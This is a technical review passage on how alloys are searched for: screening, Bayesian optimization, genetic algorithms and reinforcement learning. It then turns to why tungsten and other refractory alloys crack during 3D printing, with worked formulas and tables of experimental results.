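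In *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)*, Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026) listed and scored alloys with thermodynamic software, which is slower than a surrogate. Varying eight elements in steps of 4% gave 3.37 million compositions. Experts' limits on each element removed more than half of these, and the software successfully evaluated 1.49 million of the rest. About 27,000 passed the test for forming a single kind of crystal.

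*High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys for Strength and Plasticity* describes a similar screening of more than 100,000 refractory alloys with surrogate models. An equal mix of chromium, molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and vanadium stood out, with a predicted yield strength of 1,330 MPa at 900 °C and a predicted plasticity of 31.7% at room temperature. The researchers believe this combination far exceeds that of any high-entropy alloy reported so far, but a large overestimate by the models would give the same result. A similar alloy, with tungsten in place of chromium, split after about 2% strain in the Air Force tests. Evaluating every alloy on the list guarantees finding the one with the best predictions, but it doesn't correct the surrogate's errors.

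Listing and scoring every composition becomes impractical when about ten elements are varied in fine steps, or when each score takes much longer. At one minute per alloy, 4.6 million compositions would take almost nine years. If each score requires a real experiment, a laboratory can run only a few dozen.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is designed for expensive tests. It starts with a few measured alloys and fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the data. A formula called the acquisition function scores how useful a test of each untested alloy would be, based on the model's prediction and its uncertainty. The laboratory tests the alloy with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats.

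The most common acquisition function is the expected improvement, which Xian's team also used as a reward in its phase-change search. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the average has an exact formula:

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted value, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best measurement so far. $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that the new alloy beats the best one, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. Suppose the strongest alloy so far has a yield strength of 500 MPa, and there are three candidates:

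| Candidate | Predicted strength (MPa) | Uncertainty (MPa) | Chance of beating 500 MPa | Expected improvement (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 510 | 10 | 84% | 10.8 |
| B | 480 | 60 | 37% | 15.3 |
| C | 480 | 20 | 16% | 1.7 |

The method picks B, although B will probably be weaker than the current best, because B could turn out to be much stronger and a poor result uses up only one test. C has the same predicted strength as B, but its prediction is less uncertain, so C is unlikely to be much stronger than predicted.

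In *Bgolearn*, Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared their Bayesian software with random search on mathematical test functions, starting from 20 points and adding three in each round. On a smooth function of six variables, the software needed an average of 18 rounds (about 74 tests) to reach 90% of the best possible value, while random search needed 87 rounds (about 281 tests). On a bumpier function of five variables, the software needed 22 rounds and random search needed 72.

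Bayesian optimization has no clear rule for when to stop. Lookman and colleagues describe a search for hard high-entropy alloys in which the best alloy appeared in the fourth round, but the expected improvement peaked at about the fifth. Most teams stop when they are satisfied or run out of money.

The basic method also assumes that every test produces a number. An alloy that forms an unwanted phase or breaks before testing may produce none, which leaves the strength model with no data from it. Mulukutla and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance of a usable result, and lowered the scores of risky candidates without excluding them. In their alloys, vanadium added strength but also promoted a brittle compound. Three of the failures contained 24% vanadium, but so did the three strongest alloys, so a strict safety margin would have excluded the best results. The same approach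 would suit Zhuang and Rielli, since an alloy that cracks in the printer gives no strength measurement.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate alloys over many generations. It selects the best compositions, combines them in pairs and makes small random changes. For example, averaging Nb40Mo30Ti30 and Nb20Ta40W40 gives Nb30Mo15Ti15Ta20W20. A mutation might then move 5 percentage points from niobium to titanium. Random changes help keep the search from getting stuck in a family of alloys that is only decent.

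Genetic algorithms need no gradients or uncertainty estimates, but they usually need many evaluations. One version, NSGA-II, can search for a whole set of trade-offs between properties. Cao and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with Bayesian optimization on two problems with conflicting goals, scoring each method from 0 to 1 on how much of the possible range of trade-offs it covered. After 50 rounds, Bayesian optimization scored 0.87 and 0.77, and the genetic algorithm scored 0.78 and 0.66.

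Yu and colleagues allowed a genetic algorithm more surrogate predictions in their search for metallic glasses. Each method could use up to 128,000, the most that their agent could use in 1,000 episodes of 128 moves. The genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, had a success rate of 14.7% and a grid search had 5.8%, compared with 38.6% to 50.3% for the trained agents.

The gap in success rates is hard to interpret because the methods may have been scored differently. An agent succeeds if it meets every target by the end of an episode, but a grid search has no episodes. The paper also describes the older methods' rates as shares of valid samples. If those rates count each composition separately, an agent had up to 128 tries for every one the older methods had. A search that succeeds on 5.8% of independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once in 128.

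Random moves, apparently in the same environment, are a cleaner baseline. They succeeded in 7.7% of episodes, so the trained agents had clearly learned something about the surrogate. But even with only 1,000 attempts, a 5.8% success rate gives 58 successes, more than the number of alloys Yu's team cast. A laboratory with a fast surrogate needs a few excellent candidates, and a success rate does not show which method found the best ones. The comparison also left out Bayesian optimization.

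### A direct comparison with Bayesian optimization

The 2025 study by Xian and colleagues directly compared surrogate-trained and on-the-fly reinforcement learning agents with Bayesian optimization using expected improvement. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning did better in problems with six or more dimensions (quantities that can vary independently).

Two of the tests were mathematical functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, which have many false optima. The Rastrigin function is:

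$$f(x) = 10D + \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[x_i^2 - 10\cos(2\pi x_i)\right]$$

The goal is to find the function's lowest point, where every $x_i$ is zero. The squared terms form a broad bowl, and the cosine terms cover it with dips. The function's usual range has about 11 dips along each dimension, or roughly 26 billion in ten dimensions. A search can easily settle into one of these dips and miss the lowest point.

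Lookman, who worked on both the study and the later review, reports with colleagues that in the ten-dimensional version, Bayesian optimization concentrated its tests in certain regions, while the agent spread them more widely and seemed better at finding near-optimal points. Spreading tests widely helps on a surface with billions of dips. The properties of real alloys can change suddenly where a new phase appears, but there is no reason to expect regular dips like these.

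In the third test, neural networks trained on 501 records of high-entropy alloys replaced laboratory experiments. Xian and colleagues combined the networks' predictions of yield strength, ultimate strength and elongation into one score. The smallest problem had four elements (vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron). The team then added carbon and aluminum, then cobalt and nickel, and finally copper and molybdenum. Each element's share could vary in steps of 0.1%.

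The researchers used a statistical test to compare the final scores from each method's 64 runs with ten elements. The abstract reports significant improvements, with $p < 0.01$, which means that if the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. It does not give the gap's size, and with 64 runs per method, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

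Because the metals' shares must add up to 100%, an alloy of five metals has only four independent dimensions, fewer than the number at which the agents began to outperform the other methods. If Zhuang and Rielli let their agent choose freely among all nine metals in groups 4 to 6, there would be eight dimensions, and that result would be more relevant.

The study also found that combining the methods helped, with Bayesian optimization exploring early and reinforcement learning adapting later. This order makes sense because a Gaussian process can make useful predictions from a few dozen points, while an agent's network needs more examples. A project that can print only a few dozen alloys might never collect enough data to benefit from reinforcement learning.

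### How fair the comparison was

The methods started with different amounts of data. Each Bayesian search began with 20 random points, while the on-the-fly agent began with 300 random moves. Those moves require about 30 measurements if the laboratory measures only the finished alloys, but 300 if it must measure the material after every move to calculate the reward.

The paper's supplement does not specify whether those moves count toward the agent's total number of experiments. If they do, the agent outperformed the Bayesian search despite a slow start. Otherwise, it had a head start of up to 280 measurements, and a fair comparison would give the Bayesian search the same number of extra measurements. This matters less for an agent that trains on a surrogate, as Zhuang and Rielli's will, because its practice moves require no physical experiments.

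Testing both methods on neural networks allowed 64 runs of each, which nobody could afford with real alloys. Both methods also used the same networks, so prediction errors did not automatically favor either one. But 501 records cannot cover ten elements well, and the networks may have predicted false peaks or valleys in the gaps. A method that is good at finding such peaks need not be good at finding strong alloys. The networks also gave the same result for the same alloy every time, while tests on real metal vary. The alloys were limited to 10% molybdenum and included no tungsten, niobium or tantalum.

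The Bayesian baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. Expected improvement can get so close to zero that a computer cannot calculate which direction increases it. Using its logarithm solves this numerical problem. When Xian and colleagues tried this on the ten-dimensional functions, the results improved on Ackley, but both Bayesian versions still did worse than the agent on Rastrigin.

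A second improvement changes the Gaussian process's length scale, which sets how far a measurement influences predictions for other points. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random points in $D$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{D/6}$, or 1.0 in six dimensions and 3.2 in sixty. With a short length scale, the data therefore have little influence on predictions for nearly every point in a large space. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, changed the model's prior to favor longer length scales as the number of dimensions grows. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization clearly beat more complicated methods on several real problems.

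*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) found that many papers had compared new methods with weak or faulty versions of Bayesian optimization. It tested leading algorithms on six problems, with 20 runs of each, and found no convincing evidence that more complex models beat a well-built Gaussian process. Xian's study is not among the paper's examples, but it used a Matérn 5/2 similarity formula with expected improvement. Those settings resemble the older defaults that *BO-Arena* found to be much weaker than the improved method.

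However, those six problems had between 60 and 6,392 dimensions, while an alloy search usually has fewer than ten, so the change to the length scale may matter much less for alloys. Finding out would require a new run of Xian's tests.

Doumont and colleagues also give a reason not to rely heavily on mathematical test functions. On three common 100-dimensional functions, including Ackley, a different algorithm performed best on each by a wide margin. Materials researchers have few shared tests to use instead. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (Cao, 2026) provides a common environment for comparing reinforcement learning, Bayesian and evolutionary searches, but for designing crystals rather than alloys.

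### Whether the order of the moves means anything

A more basic objection to any agent that builds an alloy one element at a time is that choosing a composition is a single decision, while reinforcement learning is useful when an early choice affects what is possible later. If the agent picked the whole composition in one move, it would have no later moves to plan for, and its Q value would just be an estimate of the alloy's score, which the surrogate already provides.

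Splitting the choice of composition into steps makes it easier to compute, because an agent can make up to five choices with at most 101 options each instead of comparing 4.6 million compositions at once. The order of the choices does not affect the total reward, so it does not change which alloy is best.

The order can still affect how easily the agent learns. If tungsten always comes last, it gets whatever share is left, so the agent can try a tungsten-rich alloy only by giving every earlier metal a small share. Letting the agent choose the order avoids this, but then it can reach the same five-metal alloy in 120 ways, and the same ten-element alloy in more than 3.6 million. The network has to learn that all of these orders produce the same alloy.

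Existing agents already allow some flexibility in the order of changes to an alloy. Lookman and colleagues note that the order of substitutions in Xian's 2024 alloy search was not fixed in advance. Yu's agent could add or remove any element, so it could undo an early mistake. These designs reduce the harm from an arbitrary sequence, but the sequence is still artificial. For composition alone, the objection is largely right. The agent may find a good alloy, but its designers introduced much of the planning problem it solves.

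Processing steps, by contrast, actually happen in sequence, and an agent could respond to what happens along the way. If a scan after printing showed many pores, the agent could choose a treatment that closes them, and otherwise skip that treatment.

But if engineers choose the settings for every step in advance, they can use Bayesian optimization instead of an agent and treat the settings as extra variables. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tuned the temperature and length of a heat treatment for a nickel-titanium alloy. By building approximate knowledge of diffusion into the Gaussian process, they came within about 15 rounds close to the theoretical maximum for the property they wanted. With an ordinary Gaussian process, the search had not reached that value after 30 rounds. The case for reinforcement learning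 is therefore strongest when later steps depend on measurements made partway through.

Another possible advantage is that an agent can continue from its existing network after each batch of tests instead of starting again. Xian's phase-change work showed that pretraining on old measurements speeds up learning, but only within one alloy family. A Bayesian search also reuses old measurements. If a computer can score every recipe in an hour, remembering how to search them helps little.

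### Planning several experiments ahead

Experiments also have a natural order, because each result affects which test should come next. Ordinary expected improvement chooses each test as if it were the last.

Suppose a laboratory has two tests left. One familiar alloy would raise the best strength by 10 MPa, and a second would add 5 MPa more. A sample from an unfamiliar family would bring no gain itself, but it would have a 50% chance of revealing a better alloy in that family, which would raise the best strength by 40 MPa. A one-step search starts with the first familiar alloy and can expect a total gain of at most 15 MPa. Starting with the unfamiliar family gives an average gain of 25 MPa, because half the time the second test gains 40 MPa, and otherwise the laboratory uses it on the first familiar alloy and gains 10 MPa.

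The computation needed for planning like this grows quickly, since every possible result leads to another set of choices. In *EARL-BO*, Cheon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to do this planning. The state is all measurements so far, an action is the next point to test, and the reward is any improvement on the best result.

The agent trains on a Gaussian process fitted to the real data. When it picks a point, the program draws a result from the model's prediction, adds it to the imaginary data and lets the agent pick again, usually for three steps. In the first 400 of 4,000 training episodes, an existing Bayesian method chooses the points to give the agent a reasonable start. After training, the agent recommends one real test. Once the result is in, the program refits the Gaussian process and trains the agent again.

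Measurements are chosen one after another, but each choice should depend only on the data collected so far, not on the order in which they arrived. Cheon and colleagues therefore designed the network to ignore that order. In a test with eight dimensions, this version did better than one that could be influenced by the order.

The researchers tested the method on four mathematical functions with 2 to 30 dimensions, repeating each test ten times. In two dimensions, planning made little difference on most functions. In five and eight dimensions, the agent beat standard expected improvement on the three more complicated functions, but a specialized Bayesian method did best on the simplest one. In 30 dimensions, the agent did best on all four. It also finished ahead on three problems of tuning machine-learning software, though in the early rounds it was no better than its competitors and sometimes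 worse.

Planning further ahead did not always help. In one eight-dimensional test, planning three or five steps ahead worked best, and seven steps gave generally poor results. Cheon and colleagues attribute this to "planning delusion", in which the model's errors build up as the agent plans further ahead. Scarce data can cause the same problem. On a 19-dimensional task, the agent lost its advantage when it started with 5 measurements instead of 50. A new alloy project is likely to have similarly few measurements when it most needs guidance.

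In eight dimensions, each recommendation took about 14 minutes to compute, compared with 0.28 seconds for ordinary expected improvement. That would hardly matter to a laboratory that spends days making and testing each alloy. But the study included no alloys, so it is unclear whether the better planning would reduce the number of alloys needed.

The study's baselines may also have been too weak. Doumont and colleagues point out that its expected-improvement software lacked both the logarithm and the adjusted length scale, and that the study omitted the improved method Hvarfner's team had published a year earlier. They note the same omission in *Optimizing the Unknown* (Miao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which also tries to use reinforcement learning to plan more than one step ahead. Doumont and colleagues did not run either hybrid, so the hybrids might still outperform stronger baselines.

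Zhuang and Rielli could settle the question for their own alloys with little extra work. They could score every five-metal recipe with the same surrogate that they use to train their agent, and use an up-to-date Bayesian search to choose some of the alloys in each batch they print. If the agent's picks did no better in the laboratory than those from the other two methods, the simpler methods would be enough.

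## Why refractory alloys crack in the printer

Any of these search methods could select an alloy that no printer can make without cracks. Most high-performance superalloys designed for casting are prone to tiny cracks in laser powder bed fusion, according to *Large Language Model‐Informed Dual‐Track AI Framework*. Tungsten, a refractory metal, cracks even more readily, for several reasons.

### One spot of metal, from powder to part

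To make a tungsten part, the printer spreads a layer of powder about 0.03 mm thick, and a laser beam about 0.1 mm wide sweeps over it at, say, 500 mm per second. The beam crosses each spot in a fifth of a millisecond. In that time the powder has to heat up by 3,400 °C, melt and fuse with the solid metal beneath it. The heat then drains into the part and the liquid freezes, often as tall crystals that grow upward from the ones below.

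Pak, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2025), in *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation*, estimate the size of the pool of liquid with Rosenthal's equation, an old welding formula that treats the laser as a moving point of heat. It puts the end of the pool at a distance $L$ behind the beam:

$$L = \frac{\varepsilon P}{2\pi k\,(T_m - T_0)}$$

Here $P$ is the laser power, $\varepsilon$ the fraction of it the metal absorbs, $k$ the metal's thermal conductivity, $T_m$ its melting temperature and $T_0$ its starting temperature. If the metal absorbs 120 watts, the liquid trails the beam by about 0.5 mm in a nickel superalloy but only 0.06 mm in tungsten (using rough conductivities for hot metal of 28 and 100 W/m·K). The formula isn't accurate for a pool smaller than the beam, but the liquid does trail much less in tungsten. Tungsten freezes almost as soon as the beam has passed because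 it conducts heat so well and melts at such a high temperature.

Soon after a spot of metal cools, the laser remelts one edge of it while scanning the neighboring line, then remelts its top while building the next layer. For several layers after that, the spot reheats without melting. *A critical review on additive manufacturing of refractory alloys* attributes defects and internal stresses in printed metal to these repeated cycles, and reports that the properties of refractory alloys make both worse.

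Some of the defects the cycles leave behind are useful. *Intrinsic edge dislocations promote high temperature strength* (2026) found that dislocations created during printing helped refractory high-entropy alloys deform at high temperatures and harden as they did so. Printing can therefore improve these alloys if they don't crack in the process.

### Too little energy and too much

Engineers often summarize the laser settings in one number, the energy density:

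$$E = \frac{P}{v\,h\,t}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the scan speed, $h$ the spacing between neighboring lines and $t$ the layer thickness. A 300-watt laser moving at 500 mm/s, with lines 0.1 mm apart and layers of 0.03 mm, delivers 200 joules per cubic millimeter. That is at the top of the range Cunningham, Lang and colleagues (2023) used for tungsten and three of its alloys in *Alloying Effects on the Microstructure and Properties of Laser Additively Manufactured Tungsten*. Heating and melting a cubic millimeter of tungsten takes only about 15 joules. The rest of the energy reflects off the surface, flows into the part or boils metal away.

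With too little energy, the melt pool doesn't reach far enough down or sideways to join the metal around it, which leaves large, irregular gaps called lack-of-fusion pores. Too much energy boils the metal, and the vapor pressure drills a deep, narrow hole in the pool that traps gas when it collapses. Engineers call this keyholing. A third fault, balling, occurs when the liquid beads up instead of spreading out.

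Energy density is only a rough guide to these faults. Doubling both the power and the speed leaves it unchanged, but the pool becomes a different shape. Pak and colleagues therefore test for lack of fusion with the pool's width $W$ and depth $D$:

$$\left(\frac{h}{W}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t}{D}\right)^2 \le 1$$

If the lines are 0.1 mm apart and the layers are 0.04 mm thick, a pool 0.14 mm wide and 0.06 mm deep gives a sum of 0.95, which passes. If the pool shrinks to 0.12 mm wide and 0.05 mm deep, the sum rises to 1.33 and gaps are likely. Similar rules of thumb cover the other faults. The pool should be more than 1.5 times as wide as it is deep to avoid keyholing, and less than about three times as long as it is wide to avoid balling. The researchers call the balling rule simplistic.

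A computer can run these checks over a grid of powers and speeds and mark each combination that should cause a fault. The result is a printability map, and the unmarked area is the range of settings that should work. The larger that area, the more forgiving the alloy. Sheikh, Vela and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Chemistry and Additive Manufacturing Design Spaces*, go a step further and reduce the whole grid to one number per alloy. One of the quantities they add up is a normalized energy density:

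$$\text{NED} = \frac{\eta P}{v\,h\,t\,\rho\,C_p\,(T_L - T_0)}$$

The numerator is the power the metal absorbs. The denominator is the power needed to heat the same volume of metal to its melting point, calculated from its density $\rho$, its heat capacity $C_p$ and the temperature $T_L$ at which it is fully liquid. Thermodynamic software can supply most of these values for an alloy that nobody has made, so a score of this kind could be used directly in the agent's reward.

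Pak and colleagues automated much of the procedure by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, access to thermodynamic software and a melt-pool calculator. The model could take a composition, look up its properties and draw the map for lack of fusion. The default settings would cause problems for this project because the program looks for the melting point between 500 and 3,500 K, and tungsten melts at about 3,695 K.

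More importantly, these maps cover only pores and beads, so a tungsten part can pass every check and still be full of cracks.

### Other kinds of printer

In directed energy deposition, a nozzle blows powder or feeds wire into the laser's path. The beam is usually wider and moves more slowly than in a powder bed. In one tungsten study from Carnegie Mellon University, the laser spot was 3 mm across and moved at 5 mm per second, so it took 0.6 seconds to pass a point, about 3,000 times as long as in the powder-bed example. The metal freezes more slowly, and the parts are coarser. The method suits alloy research because the machine can feed different powders and make many compositions quickly.

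Electron-beam printers work in a vacuum, which keeps oxygen away. The beam can also heat the whole powder bed before melting each layer, keeping the part hot throughout the build, above 1,000 °C if necessary. At that temperature, tungsten stays ductile until the build is over. The drawbacks are a rougher surface and the loss of elements that evaporate easily. *Processing of Tungsten Through Electron Beam Melting* describes work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on how printer settings affect the number of defects in pure tungsten.

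An alloy can therefore be printable on one machine but not another. If Rielli uses an electron beam again, as with IN738, some alloys that would crack under a laser may print without cracking, and published results from laser printers will understate how printable they are.

### Stress in a metal that cannot stretch

Hot metal shrinks as it cools. A freshly frozen line of metal sits on a colder, solid part that holds it in place, so it can't shrink freely and ends up in tension. If the part blocks the contraction completely, the stress is:

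$$\sigma = E_Y\,\alpha\,\Delta T$$

Here $E_Y$ is the metal's stiffness (Young's modulus), $\alpha$ is its thermal expansion per kelvin and $\Delta T$ is the drop in temperature. For tungsten, with a stiffness of 400 GPa, an expansion of 4.5 millionths per kelvin and a drop of 500 K:

$$\sigma = 400\ \text{GPa} \times 4.5\times10^{-6} \times 500 = 0.9\ \text{GPa}$$

The estimate uses a drop of 500 K rather than the full 3,400 K because tungsten can yield and relieve much of the stress while it is above its ductile-to-brittle transition. Cunningham and colleagues put the transition at about 450 °C, so cooling from there to the temperature of an unheated build plate is a drop of roughly 500 K. The estimate also assumes that the part constrains the layer in only one direction. If the part constrains it along both its length and its width, the stress is about 1.25 GPa in each direction.

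The same sum for other metals gives a surprising order:

| Metal | Stiffness (GPa) | Expansion (millionths per kelvin) | Stress from a blocked 500 K contraction (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium | 105 | 7.3 | 0.38 |
| Tantalum | 186 | 6.3 | 0.59 |
| Molybdenum | 330 | 4.8 | 0.79 |
| Tungsten | 400 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Nickel | 200 | 13.4 | 1.34 |

Nickel has the highest figure, 1.34 GPa, yet it is far less likely to crack this way because it starts to stretch at a small fraction of that stress and never reaches the full value. Cold tungsten is brittle and barely stretches, so the stress keeps building until something breaks.

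The stress a brittle metal can withstand depends on the size of its flaws. A crack of length $2a$ inside the metal starts to spread when the stress reaches $K/\sqrt{\pi a}$, where $K$ is the metal's toughness. With a toughness of 8 MPa√m, which is plausible for tungsten at room temperature, a stress of 0.9 GPa would spread a crack 0.05 mm long. This length is half the width of the laser beam in the example, so an ordinary gap between two lines could be large enough to start a crack.

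The simplest remedy is to heat the build plate. If the transition is at 520 °C and the plate is at 300 °C, the metal cools through only 220 K of its brittle range during the build, and the stress estimate falls to 0.4 GPa. The part still has to cool to room temperature afterward, but it can cool slowly and evenly, with little to stop any one region from shrinking. The scan path can also help. Short lines bring the laser back before the metal has cooled, and rotating the lines between layers keeps stress from building up along one axis.

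Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers filmed tungsten with a high-speed camera and found that heating plates and rods above the transition could eliminate cracking. However, the researchers concluded that preheating would be less effective in a printer. Powder has far more surface area than solid metal, and heat helps the impurities on that surface spread.

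### The last liquid to freeze

An alloy can also tear before it is fully solid. A pure metal freezes at one temperature, while most alloys freeze over a range, and the liquid changes along the way. The usual estimate, the Scheil equation, assumes that atoms mix freely in the liquid and don't move at all in the solid:

$$C_L = C_0\,f_L^{\,k-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is an element's share of the original melt, $C_L$ is its share of the remaining liquid, and $f_L$ is the fraction of the metal that is still liquid. The constant $k$ is the element's share of the newly frozen solid divided by its share of the liquid. If an element makes up 5% of the original melt and has a $k$ of 0.5, it makes up 16% of the remaining liquid when a tenth of the metal is still liquid, and 50% when a hundredth is.

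This last liquid can freeze hundreds of degrees below the first, and it sits in thin films between crystals that are already shrinking. If the crystals pull apart and no more liquid can flow in, the film tears, which metallurgists call hot cracking. Thermodynamic software can calculate a new alloy's freezing range, and designers have often tried to keep that range narrow. Some newer measures focus on the end of freezing. Kou's criterion measures how far the temperature must fall before neighboring crystals grow together. Sheikh and colleagues favor a later version that also accounts for how much the metal shrinks as it solidifies. They calculated both for 299 alloys of iron, nickel and cobalt to show how quickly a computer can do so.

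Neither measure is enough for refractory alloys. Pure tungsten is not the safest metal to print, even though it has no freezing range. An agent rewarded only for a narrow freezing range would choose it.

A wide freezing range can even help prevent cracks. Cunningham and colleagues chose to add nickel and iron to tungsten partly because they extend the freezing range. Earlier researchers had suggested that plenty of liquid late in freezing would let the metal adjust as its crystals shrank. Enough liquid can flow into a crack and close it, but a thin film that cannot refill makes cracking more likely. A scoring program would need more than the freezing range to distinguish these two cases.

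Researchers don't agree on what to call the cracks in tungsten. Sheikh and colleagues class them as thermal-shock cracks, separate from hot cracks. Cunningham and colleagues use "hot cracking" for any cracking that occurs at elevated temperatures, including tungsten's. Anyone building a database of printed alloys from published papers would need to check what each paper means by "hot cracking".

### Oxygen between the crystals

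Powder carries oxygen into the part on the surface of its particles. Particles 0.03 mm across have more than 300 times the surface area of a 1 cm cube containing the same amount of metal. Solid tungsten dissolves very little oxygen, so as the metal freezes, the oxygen collects between the crystals and forms oxides and pores. These weaken the boundaries between the crystals just as the stress on them is rising.

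Filling the printer's chamber with argon reduces the problem. The Carnegie Mellon team lowered the oxygen in its chamber to below 10 parts per million before printing, and according to its paper, the same approach can produce tungsten parts with 11 to 37 parts per million of oxygen. But purging the chamber does not remove oxygen already on the powder.

Changing the alloy's composition can reduce this problem in two ways. One is to use niobium or tantalum, which can dissolve much more oxygen than tungsten, though too much oxygen makes them brittle as well. The other is to add an element that binds oxygen in a less harmful form, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues tried zirconium carbide.

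### Changing the recipe to stop the cracks

Cunningham and colleagues printed small cylinders from four powders: pure tungsten, tungsten with 0.5% zirconium carbide, tungsten with 3.5% nickel and 1.5% iron, and tungsten with all three additions. They used similar settings for each, then examined the inside of the cylinders with X-ray scans.

| Powder | Cracks | Pores | Density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
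| Tungsten | Extensive | Fewest | 15.7 |
| With zirconium carbide | Fewer | More than pure tungsten | 14.8 |
| With nickel and iron | None seen | Most | 16.5 |
| With all three | None seen | Fewer than with nickel and iron alone | 16.2 |

The carbide shrank the crystals from tens of micrometers to a much smaller size. Smaller crystals spread the same contraction over more boundaries, so each boundary opens less. The researchers found no carbide in the region they examined closely. It had probably broken down in the heat, and its zirconium had combined with oxygen to form zirconium oxide. The nickel and iron gathered into small ductile regions between the tungsten crystals and filled the cracks as they opened.

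The measured densities don't fully agree with the scans. Solid tungsten has a density of 19.25 g/cm³, so the pure tungsten cylinder was about 18% empty space. If the additions are percentages by weight, the nickel-iron sample was only about 9% empty, although it appeared to have the most pores in the scans. Cracks also take up space, and those too fine for the scans to detect may explain some of the mismatch, but the ranking for pores is still less certain than the ranking for cracks. None of the four samples was close to solid metal, partly because the team did not try to optimize the settings.

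Nickel and iron are unsuitable for preventing cracks in alloys meant for extreme heat because both melt below 1,550 °C. The regions that hold the alloy together would melt at temperatures where tungsten is still strong. Other researchers have made use of this low melting point by melting the nickel-iron regions after printing, so that the liquid filled the remaining cracks. The resulting alloy could stretch but was unsuitable for a rocket nozzle.

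Rhenium makes tungsten less brittle without lowering its melting point so much. *Selective Laser Melting of Tungsten-Rhenium Alloys* (2021) compared pure tungsten with alloys containing 5% and 25% rhenium by weight. The 25% alloy had far fewer cracks than pure tungsten and smaller, more evenly shaped crystals. It reached 97.6% of its full density. The remaining cracks are difficult to close, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a treatment at 2,400 °C in hydrogen followed by another at 2,000 °C under 200 MPa. A conference abstract, *Investigating the Microstructure and High-temperature Mechanical Properties of Additively Manufactured W-Re Alloys* (2025), describes printing tungsten with 7% and 25% rhenium, pressing the parts while hot to reduce the cracks, and testing them in tension at up to 2,000 °C. It doesn't report the strengths, which would show how much high-temperature strength survives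 printing.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has also printed a tungsten-rhenium alloy, which is pictured in its article *Researchers Sidestep Cracking in Additive Manufacturing of Refractory Metals*, but the study described there is about tantalum. The team concluded that making printed metal as dense as possible, the usual aim, is the wrong priority for refractory metals. It chose conditions that left more pores than engineers normally accept but produced fewer cracks. This is reasonable because a crack has a sharp tip that concentrates stress, and a round pore has no such tip. The laboratory says it has optimized alloys and settings for all the refractory metals, but it gives no figures.

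### Tungsten alloys chosen for ductility

In *Computational Design of Ductile Additively Manufactured Tungsten-Based Refractory Alloys* (January 2026), Abdelmaqsoud, Sinclair and colleagues on the Carnegie Mellon team tried to predict cracking from composition alone. They searched mixtures of tungsten, tantalum and niobium for ductile alloys with high melting points. They used the Pugh ratio as a proxy for ductility. This ratio is a crystal's resistance to changing volume divided by its resistance to changing shape. A crystal with a high ratio tends to shear before its bonds break, so it is more likely to bend than to crack.

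The team first used a machine-learning model that imitates quantum-mechanical calculations to calculate the ratio for all 66 compositions of the three metals in steps of 10%, including the pure metals and the pairs. The team estimated each composition's melting point as an average of the three metals' melting points, and required at least 3,300 K (about 3,030 °C). The best compromises all contained about 10% niobium.

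Full quantum-mechanical calculations then gave a different picture. The fast model had predicted that ductility would fall steadily as tungsten increased. In the slower calculations, the ratio rose until tungsten reached 40 to 50%, and only then fell. The researchers responded by changing the measure. In place of the average resistance to shear, they used the resistance to one particular distortion, which earlier work had linked to the way tungsten splits:

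$$\text{ratio} = \frac{K}{C'}, \qquad K = \frac{C_{11}+2C_{12}}{3}, \qquad C' = \frac{C_{11}-C_{12}}{2}$$

The constants $C_{11}$ and $C_{12}$ describe the stress that develops in the crystal when it is stretched along one of its axes. The new ratio drops sharply between 50 and 60% tungsten.

The team printed walls by directed energy deposition with a 4,750-watt laser, on a niobium plate without preheating. It polished cross-sections, photographed them under an electron microscope and measured the total length of the cracks between crystals. The printed compositions differed somewhat from the intended ones:

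| Tungsten | Tantalum | Niobium | Cracks between crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 12% | Widespread |
| 64% | 26% | 10% | Widespread |
| 56% | 32% | 12% | Widespread |
| 51% | 37% | 13% | Widespread |
| 30% | 57% | 13% | None visible |
| 23% | 67% | 10% | None visible |

Two alloys with melting points above 3,000 °C were printed on a cold plate without visible cracks between their crystals. That is a success, but it is less convincing as evidence for the Pugh ratio. Niobium content hardly varied, so the samples differed mainly in how much tungsten had replaced ductile tantalum. The same result could have been predicted from the rule "use less tungsten", without any quantum mechanics. A better test would compare alloys with the same tungsten content but different Pugh ratios. No sample had between 30 and 51% tungsten, so the experiment also can't identify the tungsten content at which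 cracking starts.

The walls also contained unmelted tungsten and tantalum particles, neighboring tracks failed to join in the lower layers, and some walls came away from the plate. The researchers measured cracks only near the top and avoided poorly bonded areas to isolate the effect of composition. They didn't test strength or ductility, so "ductile" in the title is still a prediction. The two crack-free alloys are also heavy because they are mostly tantalum. The density formula gives 16.3 g/cm³ for the lighter one, nearly twice the density of a superalloy.

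Abdelmaqsoud and colleagues saw no cracks of the kind that form as the metal solidifies, which they credit to the laser's low speed and large spot. Cracking would be harder to avoid in a powder bed.

### Searching for settings that work

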